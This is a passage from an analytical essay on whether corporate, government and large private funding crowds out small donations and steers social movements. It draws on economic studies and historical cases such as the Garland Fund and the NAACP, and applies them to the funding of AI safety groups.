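| Booth, two evenings each | $52.27 | $10.56 | $7.50 | $18.06 | 5.6 |
| First experiment, per student | $23.13 | $9.70 | $3.81 | $13.51 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, per student | $43.30 | $19.69 | $5.29 | $24.98 | 4.5 |

In the first experiment, gifts fell by $13.43 while the company gave $3.81. This makes c about 3.5, meaning that each dollar from the company reduced gifts to the charity by about $3.50. The fall in gifts was statistically significant in both experiments, but the fall in the total was significant only in the second and narrowly missed significance in the first.

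Krishna's explanation is that people treat the purchase as their good deed, even though they also benefit from it. When explaining their choices, more than half of the students offered linked products mentioned their own benefit, compared with 23% and 14% of the other students in the two experiments. Students who gave more also said they were more content. But the groups with and without linked products were about equally content, so the evidence that such products make people unhappy is weak.

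These rates are probably much higher than they would be in real shops. The students had to divide a fixed sum between products and charity, so every extra dollar spent on headphones was a dollar less for children with AIDS. A shopper can buy yoghurt with her grocery money without reducing her charitable giving. The stakes were also small. Nobody in the first experiment could lose more than $2, and all but one of the students in the second would never have received the products they gave up.

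The booth used real money, but Krishna compared different evenings, and a smaller crowd could explain part of the fall. Buyers may also have considered the whole $2.50 a gift. Fifteen people bought cans for a total of $37.50, and others gave $10.56. The combined $48.06 is close to the $52.27 collected on the evenings without cans. So people may have felt they were giving about as much as before, even though most of their money paid for energy drinks.

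The rate also depends on how much the company gives. In the second experiment, students spent an average of $43.95 on linked products, and the company passed on 12% of it. It would have had to pass on 54% to make up for the $23.61 fall in gifts. Krishna claims only that linked products don't always increase the total, and agrees that a larger company donation could change the result. The average campaign in German shops gave 3.2% of the price, which would make c higher still if shoppers reduce their gifts in proportion to what they spend, but c should be much lower if they reduce them in proportion to what the company gives.

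*A Commercial Gift for Charity* (Soetevent, Bao and Schippers, 2016) models the second case. A person who gives an amount g loses g but gets satisfaction worth α√g, where α measures how much she enjoys giving. She gives until another cent would add less satisfaction than it costs, which happens at g = α²/4. If α is 2, she wants to give €1. If 43 cents of what she spends on a product already goes to charity, she gives only 57 cents herself, so c is 1.

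Someone who never gives has an α of zero, so when that person buys the same product, the cause keeps all 43 cents and c is 0. Someone who would have given 20 cents stops giving, and c is 20/43, or about 0.47. The average c therefore depends on how many buyers were already donors, which supports the argument that cause-related marketing is useful because it reaches people who ignore appeals. In this model, c can exceed 1 only if buyers overestimate the company's gift. If they think the company gives 20 cents per packet when it gives 5, they may cut their own gifts by 20 cents, making c equal to 4.

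Soetevent and two colleagues tested the model on 102 people at the University of Groningen. In each of fifteen rounds, buyers had 15 units of money, worth €2 each, and needed one item. They could buy it from another participant, who had to give part of the price to the Red Cross, or from a computer that sold at cost and gave nothing. Either way, they could also give to the Red Cross separately. The researchers compared how much the same people gave separately when they bought from a participant and when they bought from the computer.

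When the seller gave 2% of the price, or about 0.17 units, buyers' separate gifts fell by 0.19. When the seller gave a fixed 0.43 units, separate gifts fell by 0.48, so c was about 1.1 in both cases. But when the seller gave 5% of the price, also a little over 0.4 units, separate gifts fell by only 0.10. That makes c about 0.25, and the fall could have been due to chance. Soetevent and colleagues call this result puzzling. The comparisons rest on 12, 7 and 12 buyers, so the differences between them may mean little.

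Total donations were no lower in any of these versions than in a control group where sellers gave nothing. In the 5% version they were more than twice as high, mostly because buyers also gave more separately. One buyer in the fixed-amount version usually gave nothing extra when the seller donated 0.43 units, but gave exactly 0.43 when buying from the computer. This buyer seems to have learned how much to give from the seller's promise. The researchers think such behaviour made their estimate of crowding out slightly too high.

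Heger, Slonim and colleagues (2021), in *Altruism among Consumers as Donors*, studied the Sydney Opera House, which both sells things and asks for donations. They asked 1,090 people, many of them fans of the Opera House on Facebook, to divide 500 Australian dollars among Opera House vouchers, a donation to the Opera House, and a shopping mall gift card. Five participants, drawn at random, had one of their choices carried out. The researchers varied the prices to see whether people would replace vouchers with donations, or donations with vouchers. Vouchers and donations replaced each other only weakly, and the result could have been due to chance.

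When the donation went to a children's hospital instead, the link was clearer but still small. A 10% rise in the price of one option increased demand for the other by about 1.2%. People who felt attached to the Opera House behaved differently once they learned that voucher sales paid for the same work as donations. According to the paper's introduction, their buying and giving rose together, but its abstract describes the opposite change. If the introduction is right, a group that starts selling T-shirts may have the least reason to worry about losing gifts from its committed supporters.

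A further experiment could have helped explain why the estimates differ so much, but its registry entry lists no results. Palma and Sinha (2019), in *The Crowding-Out Effect of Seller's Contribution on Private Donations*, registered a plan to have 200 people divide money between themselves and a cocoa grower in Ecuador. In some rounds a foundation would also give the grower a fixed sum, and in others its gift would depend on how much the participants bought. They predicted that total donations would rise only among people who valued giving directly more than giving through a purchase.

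Experiments in real shops have larger samples, but they measure sales and can't show whether customers later gave less to charity, because shops have no record of what their customers give elsewhere. *An experimental test of cause-related marketing and charitable giving* (Murphy, Conlin and Haugstad, 2023) studied a toy shop in Anchorage that made a donation only when a customer spent above a minimum. Slightly more customers reached the minimum, and sales rose modestly. The Chinese trial with more than 40,000 phone customers, described by Chicago Booth, also measured sales.

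A study that tracked customers' gifts would need an enormous sample. At the German average of 6.4 cents on a €2 packet, someone who buys ten packets raises 64 cents for the cause. If c is 1, that person's gifts for the year fall by 64 cents. If yearly gifts have a standard deviation of €200, a researcher would need about 1.6 million shoppers in each group to detect the fall reliably. Even with a c of 4, each group would need about 100,000. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find out soon how much giving everyday purchases displace, though the amount for a single shopper must be small.

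### Do large grants replace small gifts?

A simple theory predicts a c of exactly 1 for grants too. If donors care only about how much a soup kitchen can spend, someone who planned to give $50 can keep it when the government provides $50 more. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) explains why real donors don't behave like this. Many enjoy giving or want other people to think well of them. A grant can also persuade them that a charity is good, which would make them give more.

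Most of the research concerns government grants. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) pooled earlier estimates, about two-thirds of which showed crowding out and one-third crowding in. The results differed greatly by method. An extra dollar of government support reduced gifts by 64 cents on average in experiments (c = 0.64) but increased them by 6 cents in other data (c = −0.06).

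The experiments probably exaggerate crowding out, because they make the other source of money obvious. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an experiment in which a donor started with $18 and the recipient with $2, or, in another version, with $15 and $5. A donor who cared only about the final amounts would give exactly $3 less in the second version, and could easily work this out. But few people who give to a homeless shelter know how much the state gave it that year.

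But ordinary data can hide crowding out. After a hurricane, the Red Cross gets more government money and more private gifts, so the two rise together even if each grant discourages some donors. To correct for this, the economist Abigail Payne used only the part of grants that she could predict from a state's overall aid payments to individuals, which don't depend on a particular charity's popularity. Her estimate of c rose from about zero to about 0.5. The average of −0.06 includes many studies without such a correction, so it is probably too low.

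In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 to examine what more than 8,000 American charities, mostly providers of social services, did after receiving a grant. For every $1,000 from the government, private donations fell by $727 (a c of about 0.73), but not because donors chose to give less in response to the grant.

| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change in the charity's money |
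|---|---|
| The grant | +$1,000 |
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$45 |
| Gifts lost because the charity did less fundraising | −$772 |
| Savings on fundraising | +$137 |
| Left for other work | +$410 |

The charities lost so much because they cut back on fundraising, and each dollar they cut cost them more than $5 in gifts. Andreoni suggests that many charities set a target for the year and stop fundraising when they reach it, even if another dollar spent would still bring in several. Managers would often rather spend the money on the charity's main work, and charity-rating sites give lower scores to charities that spend heavily on fundraising.

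If the charities had continued fundraising as before, they would have kept their gifts and gained the extra $45. Andreoni and Payne therefore suggest that governments could require charities to match part of each grant with new donations. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation required something similar of its anti-smoking coalitions, though for legal reasons.

These findings may not carry over to campaign groups. Andreoni and Payne left environmental charities out of their main sample because including them pulled the results to an extreme. They also dropped charities that never spent anything on fundraising, since those had no fundraising to cut. The split in the table depends on which charities they included, and in some versions donors' own reactions caused up to 30% of the loss.

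Two later studies that Andreoni describes found different overall effects. Among 13,000 Canadian charities, crowding out (c) was close to 1. People who gave directly gave more after a grant, but the charities raised less through events such as gala dinners. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for lottery grants of over £60,000. Some winners had scored about the same as applicants who got nothing, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The winners' total income rose, with signs of crowding in, and the effect was strongest at charities with incomes below £1 million. Donors may learn more from a grant to a small charity because they know less about it to begin with.

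Newer evidence on large private gifts points the same way as the British study. MacKenzie Scott has given billions of dollars to charities without restrictions and usually without warning. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, compared 567 charities that received her gifts with similar ones that didn't. The average gift was $8.4 million, roughly a year's income for the typical recipient. Within two years, the recipients had also received extra contributions worth 64% of the gift, so c was −0.64.

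That makes a $1 million gift worth $1.64 million to the charity. Spending on fundraising explains little of the increase, which suggests that Scott's choice worked as an endorsement. A three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, reported in Fortune (2025), also found that other donors had not withdrawn, though many people had expected them to. Scott's gifts also differ from most government grants in ways that might matter. They were well publicised, and recipients had no reason to expect another, which gave them a strong incentive to keep fundraising.

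But these results don't show that small donors gave more. Walsh counts government grants as well as private gifts, and doesn't separate a thousand people giving $50 from one foundation giving $50,000. Scott also chose the recipients, and her advisers may have spotted groups that were about to do well anyway, even though Walsh matched each group with four charities that had similar finances and growth beforehand. At charities that mostly pass money on to others, government grants had replaced the extra private donations two years after the gift.

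*How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Dean Karlan and John List, 2012) reports an experiment that avoids the problem of how a donor picks recipients. A development charity offered to match people's gifts, telling some that the matching money came from the Gates Foundation and others only that it came from an anonymous donor. Naming the Gates Foundation raised more money, especially from people who had already given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported. Karlan and List (2014) also reported that the Gates match raised more than offering no match, and that the effect continued after the matching offer ended.

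The most natural explanation is that people trusted the foundation to check the charity, though the researchers couldn't rule out others. A match also pays out only when somebody else gives, so it encourages small gifts in a way an ordinary grant doesn't. But a famous funder can also discourage donors. According to IZA World of Labor, when a 1986 tax reform made giving more expensive in the United States, donors reduced their gifts most to charities they thought had plenty of other funding.

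### Does one cause take from another?

The Ice Bucket Challenge made many people ask whether a successful appeal takes money from other charities. In the summer of 2014, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads and dared their friends to do the same, give to research on the nerve disease ALS, or both. The ALS Association, an American charity, raised about $115 million. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in Quartz that summer that most of this money would otherwise have gone to other charities. His own non-profit had found that 50 cents of each dollar it raised would have gone to charity anyway, and he bet that the share for the challenge was much more than half.

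If MacAskill was right, other charities lost well over $57 million. But Americans gave about $358 billion in 2014, so even a loss of the full $115 million would be 0.03% of the total, far too small to find in national figures. The rise in total giving that year doesn't settle the question either, because giving might have risen without the challenge. Someone would have had to track participants' gifts to other charities before and after the challenge, and it seems nobody did. MacAskill was extrapolating from his own non-profit's fundraising to a very different campaign.

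Disaster appeals are better documented. In *Lift and Shift* (2022), Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm report that appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of aid charities that raises money together, increased British donors' total giving. Donors changed when they gave to other charities, but they didn't give them less overall. In a 2021 paper on deadly American tornadoes, Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx also found that giving rose without an offsetting fall elsewhere.

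Most people don't seem to have a fixed sum for charity that every appeal must share. Asking can change how much they give. Andreoni describes an experiment in which Salvation Army bell-ringers stood outside a suburban supermarket. When they covered both doors, saying "please give today" nearly doubled donations compared with ringing without speaking. When they stood at one door and asked, use of the other door rose by 30%, because people were avoiding a request they expected to accept. This suggests that a new cause can raise new money by asking, though some donors may wish they hadn't been asked.

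Disasters may be unusual, however, because they are in the news, plainly urgent, and temporary. A cause that asks for money every month might use up more goodwill. Heger and colleagues quote a 2019 review that found some evidence of donor fatigue but concluded from most studies that "gifts today do not cannibalize gifts tomorrow". UniDistance's *Nonprice differentiation in charitable fundraising* describes recent trials by Schmitz and Grieder with the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 300,000 potential donors. Letting people choose between several causes raised more money than asking for one. The researchers found no fall in later gifts to the Red Cross, but the trials can't show whether other charities received less.

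Laboratory results from Krishna's second experiment are less encouraging. The company's donations sometimes went to a children's AIDS charity and sometimes to homeless shelters. Students gave the AIDS charity $43.30 when the company gave nothing, $17.48 when the company gave to the same charity, and $21.90 when it gave to the shelters. The difference between the last two amounts could be chance. When the company supported the shelters, then, the AIDS charity received about half as much from students and nothing from the company. The doubts about token budgets apply here too, but the result fits the idea that people who feel they have done a good deed don't much mind which cause it helped.

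When one charity receives a very large gift, similar charities are the most likely to lose donations. In *How do big gifts affect rival charities and their donors?*, Mayo (2021) found that charities close to the recipient gained donations, while those that donors saw as substitutes for it lost them. The gains were strongest for smaller gifts and smaller charities. A big gift to one cancer charity might therefore draw attention to a related charity that does different work, but reduce donations to one that does much the same work.

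Gayle and Harrison's *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses* (2026) finds that when one charity does more fundraising, its rivals tend to do less. Andreoni and Payne found a similar drop in fundraising after charities received government grants. A charity can therefore lose income to a competitor because it asks its donors less often, even if none of them has changed their mind about giving.

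### Where AI safety could lose money

Whether purchases displace donations hardly matters for AI safety at present, because the field raises almost nothing from purchases. It would matter if a group licensed its name to a company for a small share of sales and its own members bought the product. A group whose supporters already give would do better to sell to other people.

Competition between causes matters more. PauseAI has worried about taking money from other AI safety work, and Mayo's results suggest that the risk is greatest between groups that donors see as interchangeable. A street campaign and a laboratory that studies AI models do very different jobs, so they may not take much money from each other. Public donations to AI safety are also small. A campaign that recruits people who had never given to the field would displace few gifts to it, though it might take some from other charities,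 such as animal shelters and food banks.

A large funder with several causes and a fixed annual budget can give more to one cause only by giving less to another. If Coefficient Giving moves $10 million from global health to AI safety, global health charities lose $10 million. Money that a donor would otherwise have left invested doesn't take funding from other causes, at least not immediately.

The effect of large grants on small gifts is probably the most important for AI safety, although it would barely show up in measurements. Manifund expects total AI safety funding to rise by $1,286 million between 2025 and 2026. The two funds on its list that take donations from the public expect about $12 million between them. Even if the new grants wiped out all of that, small gifts would fall by less than one cent per dollar of new grants (c < 0.01). But this counts only gifts that people already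 make. A research group that can pay its staff for three years from one grant has little reason to spend a dollar or more to raise each dollar from new small donors, and it never finds out how many it could have attracted.

Small donors can also displace large ones. Suppose a group needs $2 million and Coefficient is willing to pay whatever others don't. If the public gives $300,000, Coefficient can cut its grant to $1.7 million, and c for the group is 1. The small donors have still helped the field if Coefficient spends the $300,000 on another AI safety group, but if it spends the money on malaria, they have in effect funded malaria work. Funders in Lightcone Commons openly save money this way when they split a project's cost.

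Large grants could also bring in money from other donors, as Scott's gifts seem to have done. If smaller funders follow the dominant one's judgement, as Lewars says, a grant from Coefficient may attract more grants. It is less clear whether the grant would attract donations from the public, because few people outside the field have heard of Coefficient, and those who have may conclude that its grantees don't need their $30. A matching grant would give the public a better reason to donate, since some of the funder's money would depend on their donations.

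Funders who want their grantees to keep a wider base of donors could pay for a fundraiser as part of the grant, or release some of the grant only when the group raises money elsewhere. That condition would suit a campaign group with a message for the public, but it would be a poor rule for a team doing obscure technical research, which might spend months seeking small gifts and still not receive the rest of the grant.

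## Whose priorities does the money follow?

A funder who releases part of a grant only when the group raises money elsewhere influences where the group gets its money. Funders can also influence what a group campaigns for, sometimes without setting any conditions. Social scientists call this channelling when it steers a movement towards moderate goals or methods. A foundation may do this in good faith, because it wants the movement to win and believes, perhaps correctly, that moderate methods work better.

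### How grants steer a movement

The simplest way to channel a movement is to fund its moderate groups. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation funded dozens of American civil rights groups but gave by far the largest grants to two of them, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. A Ford programme officer spoke of favouring "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street".

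This can change a movement even if no group in it changes its priorities. Suppose a moderate group spends 20% of its $1 million budget on protest, and a militant group with the same budget spends 80%. Protest gets half of the movement's money. If a foundation gives the moderate group another $2 million and the group divides its budget as before, protest's share falls to 35%, although spending on protest rises from $1 million to $1.4 million. The movement looks much more moderate even though it protests more.

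Foundations can also change the groups they fund. *Grassroots Environmental Justice Work and Philanthropy* (Ramirez, Baptista and colleagues) describes how restricted grants can draw groups towards work that doesn't confront polluters. If the $2 million in the example also led the moderate group to cut protest to 10% of its budget, protest would get $1.1 million, or 27.5% of the movement's money.

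The historian Erica Kohl-Arenas found this kind of pressure in the Californian farm workers' movement. Its leader, Cesar Chavez, set out to win the workers power and ownership of the fields, but his foundation backers refused to support strikes, boycotts or unions. He gradually turned to building homes, schools and civic organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The 'Warping Effects' of Philanthropy* (2020). Kohl-Arenas told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that many foundation employees believed in the movements they funded but had to work within their institutions' limits.

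But Chavez's union also ran the table grape boycott, one of the best-known boycotts in American history, with help from other unions and churches. The foundations' refusal to fund confrontation mattered less while others were willing to pay for it.

A third approach is to build new organisations around a moderate aim, as the sociologist Tim Bartley described in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007). In the 1980s environmental groups called for boycotts of tropical timber to protect rainforests. American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, put their money into forest certification instead. Independent inspectors check how a company manages a forest, and wood from forests that pass can carry a label. The foundations coordinated their grants to the Forest Stewardship Council, which started in 1993 and sets the standards, and to other groups that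 promoted certified wood.

Certification needed shops that would buy the wood, and protests helped persuade them. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Home Depot, a large American hardware chain, which promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood. Bartley argues that once a label existed, protests against retailers created demand for it, whatever the protesters thought of labels, so foundations didn't have to silence the radicals or buy them off.

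Whether this was a loss for the movement is debatable. Some foresters argued that a boycott would make tropical forests less valuable and encourage owners to clear them for farming. But most of the forest certified since then is in Europe and North America, not in the tropics where the campaign began.

### Who gets environmental grants

*Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) compares grants made between 1961 and 2000 with a comprehensive list of the environmental groups active in the United States in that period, because grant records alone would leave out the groups that got nothing. Foundations favoured groups that avoided protest, held conventional views of environmental problems, were older, or had offices on the north-eastern seaboard. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients, a third of which had been leading recipients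 for decades.

These results show that moderate groups did better at getting grants, but not that foundations rejected the others for protesting. Age might explain some of the difference, since an older group has a record to check and an accountant to handle a large grant. Some protest groups may never have applied. The results also don't show whether any group became more moderate after getting a grant.

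The foundations broadened their giving somewhat. By 2000, just over 5% of grants went to less conventional kinds of environmentalism, especially environmental justice, which means fighting pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Larger organisations did much of that work. Local environmental justice groups received only 3.7% of grants, up from less than 1% in earlier decades.

More recent figures are lower. Ramirez and colleagues examined 12 national foundations that gave $1.34 billion in environmental grants in 2016–17, and found that local environmental justice groups and their networks got $18 million, just over 1%. This doesn't prove that their share fell, because the two studies covered different foundations. The $1.34 billion also included grants to museums, universities and gardening clubs, which weren't competing to lead the movement.

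Interviews in the same study suggest that some foundations don't know how little they give to environmental justice groups. Staff estimates of the share of their environmental money that went to these groups ranged from 5% to 80%. None of the 14 foundations interviewed had a formal definition of an environmental justice group, so some staff may have counted money for university research on pollution in poor neighbourhoods.

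### Climate foundations and their common plan

In 1991 three large American foundations created the Energy Foundation to distribute climate money on their behalf. Grantees could apply to one office instead of several, and funders could avoid paying for the same work twice. But critics complained that the new foundation favoured business-friendly policies, and that it warned grantees who questioned its goals they might lose their money. Nisbet (2018) reports this charge in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, but also cites evidence against it from Delfin and Tang. They examined grants from the Energy Foundation and several of its backers, and found support for local activists as well as for centrist national groups.

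From 2006 several foundations paid consultants to write a shared strategy, called *Design to Win*. Between 2008 and 2011 the funders who followed it gave more than $368 million to fight climate change. They concentrated on renewable energy and on putting a price on carbon emissions, and gave very little to grassroots organising. Their main hope in Washington was a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited the country's total emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. It failed in the Senate in 2010.

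Some funders later accepted part of the blame. A climate officer at the Packard Foundation said funders had been "too technocratic, too top down", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018). Nobody can know whether a larger grassroots campaign would have saved the bill, which faced fierce opposition from conservative groups that were also well funded.

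Nisbet then examined 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. He writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the amounts he lists for them add up to $230 million, or 41%. The foundations had begun to fund more public mobilisation on climate, giving $23.3 million in all. About three-quarters of that came from MacArthur and Hewlett and went to the Nature Conservancy, a large conservation charity, and a joint project of the big environmental groups. So the foundations had responded to their critics, but mostly by funding new work at organisations they already knew.

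This history shows the risk of relying too heavily on counts of funders, because separate foundations provide less variety than they appear to if they all hire the same consultants. On Nisbet's figures, the 19 foundations count as about 11 effective funders, compared with 1.8 for AI safety in 2025. But eight of the 19 had belonged to the *Design to Win* alliance, and treating those eight as one funder lowers the number to about 2.5. They were no longer acting as one by 2011, so the real figure lies somewhere in between.

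Nuclear power is the clearest example of what the 19 foundations left out. None of the 2,502 grants promoted it, according to Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* (2018), although many energy experts thought it would be needed. Some other foundations funded groups that supported it. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* notes that one of these foundations, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, also paid for Nisbet's research.

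The foundations may have been following the movement here. Environmental groups had opposed nuclear power for decades, and Greenpeace, which depends on small donors, still opposes it. Replacing the foundations with small donors would probably not have produced more money for nuclear power.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The most detailed debate over whether a funder changed a group's priorities concerns the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an American civil rights organisation founded in 1909. In its first two decades, it campaigned mainly against lynching, the killing of Black people by white mobs. It is best known for the lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools.

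The first money for the school lawsuits came from the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Left-wing and liberal activists set it up in 1922 with about $1 million that Charles Garland had inherited and didn't want. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the fund used its money to shift the NAACP's focus from racial violence to education, a process she calls "movement capture".

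Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they dealt with racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence came first in every year until 1931. After that, education rose sharply. She connects the change to the fund's decision in May 1929 that its directors would design projects themselves and look for groups to carry them out. Before that, the fund had waited for groups to apply, and Garland had told its directors not to control the policies of the groups they supported.

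The plan for the NAACP became narrower at each stage.

| Date | Stage | Subjects | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Advice to the fund from James Weldon Johnson, the NAACP's leader | Lynching first, then legal defence, industrial workers, farmers and school funding | None specified |
| October 1929 | Proposal by a committee of the fund | Schools, voting, railways and juries, with a small sum for lynching | About $300,000 |
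| May 1930 | Plan approved by the fund, 6 votes to 5 | Schools, railways, juries and housing | $100,000 |
| 1933 | Revised plan after the stock market crash | Schools and transport | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved |
| From 1934 | Programme run by the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston | Schools | $10,000 |

Francis's most striking evidence is a set of letters from March 1930. Morris Ernst, a white lawyer on the fund's board, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send him a plan. White replied that if Ernst would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want". When he sent a draft, he told Ernst, "I have no pride of authorship". The NAACP had no other large donors, so White badly needed to keep this one.

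John Fabian Witt, a legal historian whose book *The Radical Fund* came out in 2025, sees what Francis considers capture as a shared strategy. He mainly argues that Black leaders brought the idea of working on schools to the fund. W.E.B. Du Bois, editor of the NAACP's magazine, applied in 1924 for money to study unequal schools in the South. According to Witt's *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022), Johnson, a member of the fund's board, told the fund that same year that better schools would help Black workers join the labour movement.

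On this account, the lawsuits were meant to help workers. The fund had spent most of the 1920s supporting unions and strikes, with little success, partly because many unions excluded Black workers, whom employers could use to break strikes. The fund's directors distrusted courts, but Johnson and Ernst persuaded a narrow majority of them that organising would keep failing until Black Southerners had more education, money and legal protection. Witt explains in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025) that Black leaders deliberately tied their cause to the interests of white workers because nearly 90% of the country was white.

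Francis and Witt also differ over who shaped the proposal. Francis emphasises Ernst's demands. Witt, in a passage from his book quoted in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams, 2025), attributes the reasoning to Johnson and White, who argued that Black workers did "not dare organize" and that money alone couldn't change this. Both accounts could be right, because people who need a grant often adopt a funder's reasons as their own.

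Witt also points out that the lawsuits received barely $30,000, about 3% of what the fund gave away, and that its first grant to the NAACP had supported the campaign against lynching. The 3% shows that the fund was not preoccupied with schools, but it is weak evidence about the pressure on the NAACP, because even a $1,000 gift was exceptional for the organization.

Some of Francis's evidence is weaker than it first appears. She says the fund preferred labour and education, but much of the education it paid for was workers' colleges and political publishing, which have little to do with school budgets. The letters also don't show that White was holding out for a campaign against lynching. He told Johnson which cases were ready to begin, and two of them were about voting. Once the NAACP had a school programme to run, its board would have discussed schools more often whether or not the programme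 was its own idea.

Lynchings had also fallen, from 57 in 1922 to 10 in 1929 by the Tuskegee Institute's count, though they rose to 21 in 1930. The NAACP might therefore have turned to other subjects anyway. But it didn't abandon the issue, and White led another national campaign for an anti-lynching law from 1934.

But Johnson's advice of 1924 is hard to reconcile with a purely joint strategy. Of five priorities, he ranked lynching first and school funding last. The fund reversed that order and paid for a full-time lawyer to work on one of the NAACP's several aims. It seems to have reordered the NAACP's priorities rather than imposed a new one. The NAACP continued the school lawsuits long after the money was gone, either because it believed in them or because it now had the lawyers and precedents for them.

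### When protest pays for moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines found that protesters can also influence funders. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he collected income data for seven large civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. As parts of the movement became more radical, and especially after the urban riots of the late 1960s, moderate organisations received far more money from outside supporters. The groups that had turned to Black Power, a more militant politics of Black self-reliance, lost much of their outside funding.

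Haines's data suggest that protest frightened or persuaded foundations into giving to moderates. This complicates the usual account of channelling, in which rising grants to moderates are a sign that foundations were leading the movement away from protest. The Ford Foundation's grants to "constructive" groups fit both descriptions, because it was responding to radicals by strengthening their moderate rivals.

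During the riots of the late 1960s, foundations were also growing richer, and new civil rights laws were giving moderate groups more to do, such as helping people use their new rights. But later experiments support part of Haines's explanation. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people supported a movement's moderate faction more after reading about a radical faction that used extreme tactics, and that the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

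A radical group can therefore increase a movement's income without receiving any of it. If PauseAI's street protests made a foundation more willing to fund a quiet policy institute, the grant would not appear in PauseAI's accounts. Studies that measure groups by the money they receive will undervalue this contribution and leave out any harm, such as a protest that makes a donor avoid the whole subject.

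### Small donors have preferences too

Small donors influence a group by answering some letters and throwing others away, even though they can't call its director and ask for a change of plan. A group that depends on them learns which subjects bring in money. A difference of a few cents per letter can matter. Suppose a letter costs 45 cents to send and the average gift is $40. A calm letter that brings gifts from 1% of recipients raises 40 cents per letter sent and loses 5. An alarming letter that brings gifts from 1.3% raises 52 cents and makes 7, so it is the only one the group can afford to keep sending.

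There is some evidence that alarm increases donations. In *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (2004), Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick tested different letters for an American abortion-rights group. Warning people about a law they would dislike brought in more donations. Telling them about a chance to pass a law they would like made them more willing to sign postcards, but not to give more money. A group that needs members to pay might therefore emphasise threats even when its best opportunities lie elsewhere.

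Conservation charities face a similar problem. Agathe Colléony and colleagues (2017) studied a Paris zoo's programme in which people paid to "adopt" an animal. Donors preferred charismatic species, and whether a species was endangered made little difference. The March of Dimes benefited from the same kind of preference when it put children in leg braces on its posters.

Charities can partly overcome donors' preference for appealing animals. Using data on which species visitors to two conservation websites chose, Diogo Veríssimo and colleagues (2017) estimated that more promotion could increase interest in an unappealing animal up to 26-fold, enough to match an appealing one that got no extra promotion. Groups can also advertise pandas and spend the money on wetlands, provided they haven't promised all of it to panda conservation. Small donors probably have more influence over what a group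 advertises than over what it does.

Researchers disagree about whether small donors make politics more partisan. The law professor Richard Pildes argues that they reward politicians who provoke outrage. In September 2009 Joe Wilson, a Republican congressman, shouted "You lie!" during President Obama's speech to Congress. Within days, Wilson and his Democratic opponent had each raised more than $1 million. Michael Malbin, a political scientist who favours public support for small donations, answers that small donors are no more polarising than larger ones.

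Michael Barber (2016) found that American states with higher limits on individual donations elected more extreme legislators, while states with higher limits for political action committees, which give on behalf of companies, unions and other interests, elected more moderate ones. This suggests that individuals who give to politicians, whether in large or small amounts, tend to be more ideological than organised interests. Data on small donors are poor because campaigns don't have to name people who give them $200 or less, although the large online donation platforms report such gifts.

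People who give to campaigns may differ from people who give to charities, so this evidence applies only loosely to advocacy groups. In AI safety, small donors would probably favour work on dangers that are frightening and easy to picture. That might help groups that warn about human extinction more than those that study how to measure a model's honesty.

### What Coefficient's grantees work on

AI safety has few small donors, so the preferences that matter most are those of Coefficient Giving and the people whose money it directs. One adviser to wealthy donors, who would like to see several funders of Coefficient's size, has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. The adviser doesn't say whether these organisations worked on AI safety or whether any dropped a plan as a result. Asking is sensible, since a group that ignored its main funder's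 views might have to lay off its staff. But a group can censor itself this way without Coefficient ever hearing about the idea.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Coefficient's largest donor, Good Ventures, is "not well-positioned to support" some areas and organisations. Partly for this reason, Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. On that estimate, $200,000 from an outside donor achieves as much as an extra $400,000 to $1 million from Good Ventures.

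If this is right, the field's priorities depend considerably on what Moskovitz and Tuna are comfortable funding. If the field had many funders with different tastes, one of them would already have funded the best of these neglected projects, and the gap would be much smaller. However, the estimate comes from an organisation that was trying to attract new donors, and Coefficient also gives other reasons for it, including a general shortage of money in the field. The estimate dates from October 2025, and since then newer funders may have taken up some of the best neglected projects, while Good Ventures may have moved on to less promising ones as its giving grew.

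When Coefficient declines to fund an area, a researcher working in it can look for another funder, give up, or switch to a subject that Coefficient supports. Only switching is influence in Francis's sense, though all three affect what the field produces. Funders can also affect what people say in public. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's statements, other groups that depend on the fund presumably noticed.

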